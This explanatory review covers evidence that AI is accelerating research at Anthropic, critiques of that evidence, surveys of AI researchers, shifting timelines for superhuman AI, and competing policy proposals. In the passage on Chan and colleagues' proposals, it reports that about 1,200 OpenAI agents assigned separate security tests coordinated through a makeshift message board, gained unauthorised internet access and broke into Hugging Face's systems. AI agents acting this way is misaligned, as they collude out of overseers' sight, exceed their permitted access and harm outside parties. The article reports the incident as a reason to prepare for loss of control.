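The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed where they depended on redacted evidence. It also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

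A company doesn't always benefit from exaggerating how much AI speeds up its research, because a high estimate can create obligations as well as publicity. Anthropic, for example, has a safety threshold that concerns AI doubling its pace of progress. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

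The public wording was accurate, but readers could have taken it to mean a 1.3x speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

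Faster progress could also come from bigger training runs, more experiments or more staff. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and a rough calculation makes this plausible. Cunningham and colleagues found that 1 percent more training compute goes with a score about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch index. To gain an extra 14 points in a year, which would double the old pace, a company would need training runs about 8.5 times as large as they otherwise would have been, but the supply of AI chips has only roughly tripled each year.

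METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, then by that estimate it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

Tadepalli objects to checking training compute rather than research compute. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, because new ideas are worth little until tested. Suppose AI doubles researchers' output and the company also doubles its research compute. In Greenblatt's equation, the extra labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast and the extra compute alone 1.37 times as fast. Together they would double it. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the growth in research compute reduces AI's share of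 Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, AI helped to cause the whole speed-up. But in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays fixed, so the part of the speed-up that came from buying more would disappear. Tadepalli's lower share is therefore the better guide to that scenario.

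Hiring raises a similar problem. Doubling the number of researchers has the same effect in the equation as doubling each researcher's productivity, so a company that hires quickly while adopting AI could credit AI with work that new employees did. METR examined Anthropic's staffing data, so a large error of this kind is less likely.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (September 2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but doubts that the process can sustain itself. Naam calculates that for that to happen, the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger, even if AI did all the research without people.

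Cunningham and colleagues came much closer to the threshold, but they relied on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. With the lower gains in METR's survey, the feedback would be about four to seven times too weak, so Naam's figure isn't extreme. Much of the disagreement is about how much to trust people's estimates of their own productivity.

Naam also argues that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration, and that better AI might be needed just to maintain its pace. This would explain how companies could report large gains without their models improving any faster. If steady progress requires growing research effort, and AI supplied only the growth that used to come from hiring and new chips, staff would feel much more productive while the index kept climbing at 14 points a year.

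METR's report, published six weeks later, is the best reply to this part of the essay. The report found an acceleration at Anthropic and, according to Lorica, no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This surprised sceptics of a large speed-up such as Greenblatt, who had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. But the report doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because progress can double in speed and then stay at the new rate.

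Naam's November essay relies on how AI performs in ordinary work. Forecasters often extrapolate METR's time horizons, which come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. Naam used the index scores of OpenAI's and Google's models to estimate their time horizons on such tasks at an 80 percent success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents managed at that rate in ordinary work, and 41 times as long for Google's. The length of the tasks OpenAI's agents managed also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

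The gap looks especially large when measured at 80 percent success. OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes and 46 percent of the time on tasks of two to four hours. If the curve METR uses also fits these tasks, the agents would succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours. That is still far below the 16 hours or more METR measured for Mythos Preview, but the gap is closer to eightfold. The agents' success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so many of their failures on short tasks probably have little to do with length.

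One of the criticisms Naam answers is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and its measured time horizon would be much shorter than its real one. But impossible tasks don't easily explain why OpenAI's figure grew so slowly, unless they became more common between June and October.

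Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this, because the company hasn't published success rates by task length in as much detail as OpenAI has. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete on transparency. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Naam about most of the evidence, also wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

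The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the September essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters as much as both sides think. In his introduction to the essay, he argues that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably become strongly superhuman in most of them soon, with or without an explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) adds that debates about AI safety focus too much on an explosion. But the strength of the feedback affects how much time people have to prepare. At twice the old pace, ten years of progress would take five, while in the explosion that Chan and colleagues describe it could take one.

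## What researchers and forecasters expect

Nobody can yet observe what happens after AI reaches human level at most intellectual work, so people planning for it rely partly on expert judgement. Many AI researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously but disagree about how likely it is. Several forecasters moved their forecast dates by a year or more in 2026.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared over time (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

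*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports how some respondents judged an argument much like Good's. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A small majority thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right. The argument covers technology in general and allows for new chips and factories, so the answers are only loosely related to a software intelligence explosion. It also assumes that AI does nearly all research, so the answers don't show when respondents expected that to happen.

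The forecast dates varied greatly with small changes in the wording of the question. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The date for occupations was also 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

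The combined dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. If three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent, a headline could report either the average, 40 percent, or the median, 20 percent.

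### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up all the other risks.

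Many of the same people doubted that growth would be explosive. In 16 interviews, participants were sceptical because of technical limits, most often limits on computing power. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Epoch AI's later tests only partly support this expectation, because the models had trouble both inventing a technique and reproducing a published one.

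Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved false. They had also seen more of the technology. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress and that firm believers tend to leave universities for these companies. Academics face pressures too, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

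The 80 percent figure describes the 25 people interviewed and may not hold for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The interviewers asked about risk after participants had spent much of the conversation imagining AI that does AI research, which probably made the risk seem more pressing.

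The reasons participants gave are more useful than the study's totals, some of which are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve such AI for internal or government use. In the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep it internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

### The forecasts of November 2026

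*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known forecast of a fast transition. In its scenario, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were later. The table shows how Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed since.

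| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that can do virtually everything top humans can | Median 2028 |
| November 2025 | The same | Median 2030 |
| Early 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 50% before 2029 |
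| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the coding forecast more than a year earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

Then METR published its report on Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably pass the last milestone in the table during 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

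METR's report was the group's biggest source of evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and the group calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways to turn this into a date. Simple extrapolations put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their own model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. That result deserves less weight because the model had just failed and they could not say with confidence why. The simple extrapolations are more persuasive, since one of them reaches the milestone by the end of 2027 even if progress doesn't accelerate further, though it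 still depends on AI's research judgement improving at the recent rate.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

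### Forecasts of slower change

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. His main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need years of data from medicine, management or other fields before it surpassed the experts there. METR's report has no evidence on that second step, which people who expect slower change usually see as the bottleneck.

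Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which has recently caught up on public benchmarks with companies that were thought to have better internal models. If those models were speeding up research as much as METR's report suggests, those companies should have pulled further ahead. This is weak evidence, since DeepMind may also have strong internal models, and public releases show only part of what each company has.

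In July 2026, Narayanan still expected organisations to take decades to adapt to AI. In the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti, economists who stress bottlenecks, American growth rises only slightly by 2075, but the simulation assumes that AI will resemble earlier machines.

Business leaders expect even less in the near term. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues in early 2026, executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. If AI could do virtually all office work before 2028, these predictions would hold only if firms had barely begun using it for that work by early 2029. Executives know how quickly their own firms change, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do.

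### What the two camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement between three *AI 2027* authors and both *AI as Normal Technology* authors. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

Both sides use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, they expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When AI takes over one part of a job or of AI research, they expect people to move to the remaining parts, which will limit the overall pace. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would prove their view wrong, so their view could be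 disproved by 2035.

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how quickly AI could move from human-level to superhuman. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen expect a dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers can't produce strong AGI in a laboratory, because the systems would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

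Parts of the statement already look out of date. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's results of October 2026 have already proved this wrong, unless mathematics doesn't count as science. They also expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029, but the *AI 2027* group now considers this much less certain. Both sides also predicted that AI might be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 even after beating experts on most existing benchmarks, which remains to be seen.

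### What each side asks of governments

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the most prominent statement that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. The group includes Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say an explosion "could" follow, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and give no probability. They argue for acting now because the possible harm is large and because progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking.

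They are especially worried that people will lose control of AI, and cite an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

They first ask that companies report standard figures to governments and independent auditors, such as the share of research contributions that comes from AI and the split of research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Governments could also station outside inspectors at the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

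Chan and colleagues also want governments to be able to slow an intelligence explosion. Their options include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, procedures for pausing particular work in data centres, and ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement. They warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. They also ask governments to write emergency plans, run war games and fund medical defences against biological attacks.

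In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whichever side is right, because experts disagree so much. They call this approach resilience, and it includes protecting democratic institutions, hiring more technical experts in government, requiring reports of harmful incidents and helping defenders use AI against attackers. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

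The two lists overlap a good deal. The joint statement also supports independent audits, whistleblower protection and more government expertise, and both sides agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Reporting requirements impose little burden if change is gradual and could be invaluable if it isn't, so the case for them doesn't depend on which side is right.

The two sides disagree much more about restricting development. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher behave as intended. They also expect China could probably steal the training method. The AI Futures Project rejects the normal-technology view that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without first solving the problem of making them behave as intended. If Narayanan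 and Kapoor are right, though, a pause would delay useful products and concentrate power for little benefit.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Almost all participants in Field and colleagues' interviews favoured more transparency, but they were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One pointed out that a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent.

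### How accurate earlier forecasts were

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts, including Todd's own. The table combines some of its results with those from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

| Forecast | Made by | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |
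| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time | Most forecasters on an expert panel | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters on an expert panel | 4% | 5.7% |
| Best score on a SWE-bench test, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd found that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances they predicted within six months took six to 18 months, so doubling their estimates would have worked well.

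*AI 2027* also overestimated early progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. They also found that AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted. By November, METR's estimate implied that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up grew very quickly in 2026 or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

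This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon slow down at tasks that can be clearly scored. It gives much less support to forecasts of superintelligence, because none of the predicted dates has arrived. Todd and most other forecasters, including those who were too cautious about mathematics, correctly expected little effect on employment and total output by now.

### Wording, interests and shared evidence

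Some of the evidence behind the November forecasts has the same wording problem as the surveys. METR described informal polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to report how much AI had sped up their work. In October 2026, answers went as high as 12 times. Tadepalli suspects that people who readily choose "12 times" would hesitate to say they had become 1,100 percent more productive, which means the same thing.

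In the model he uses to interpret such answers, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, a company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40 percent of the team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working only about 1.3 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, and this figure excludes the gains from it and earlier models. The true speedup is probably between 1.3 and 12 times, and asking people what they would give up is a better way to narrow that range than asking them to estimate the multiple directly.

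Many of the forecasters also have something to gain. AI companies attract investors by promising rapid progress, which is a reason to discount their staff's predictions. That applies less to Chan and colleagues' requests, because Pachocki and Clark are asking governments to inspect the companies they work for. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and their other essays into a book. These interests don't prove anyone wrong, but they make public changes of mind, such as Tadepalli's, more informative than restatements of a known position.

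Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources. Mowshowitz describes the November changes in forecasts as responses to METR's report, and the public can't see most of that report's best evidence. Tom Davidson, who helped write Chan and colleagues' paper, also built one of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues used. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were only 1.3 times. In that case, most of the forecasts that moved in November would have to move back together.
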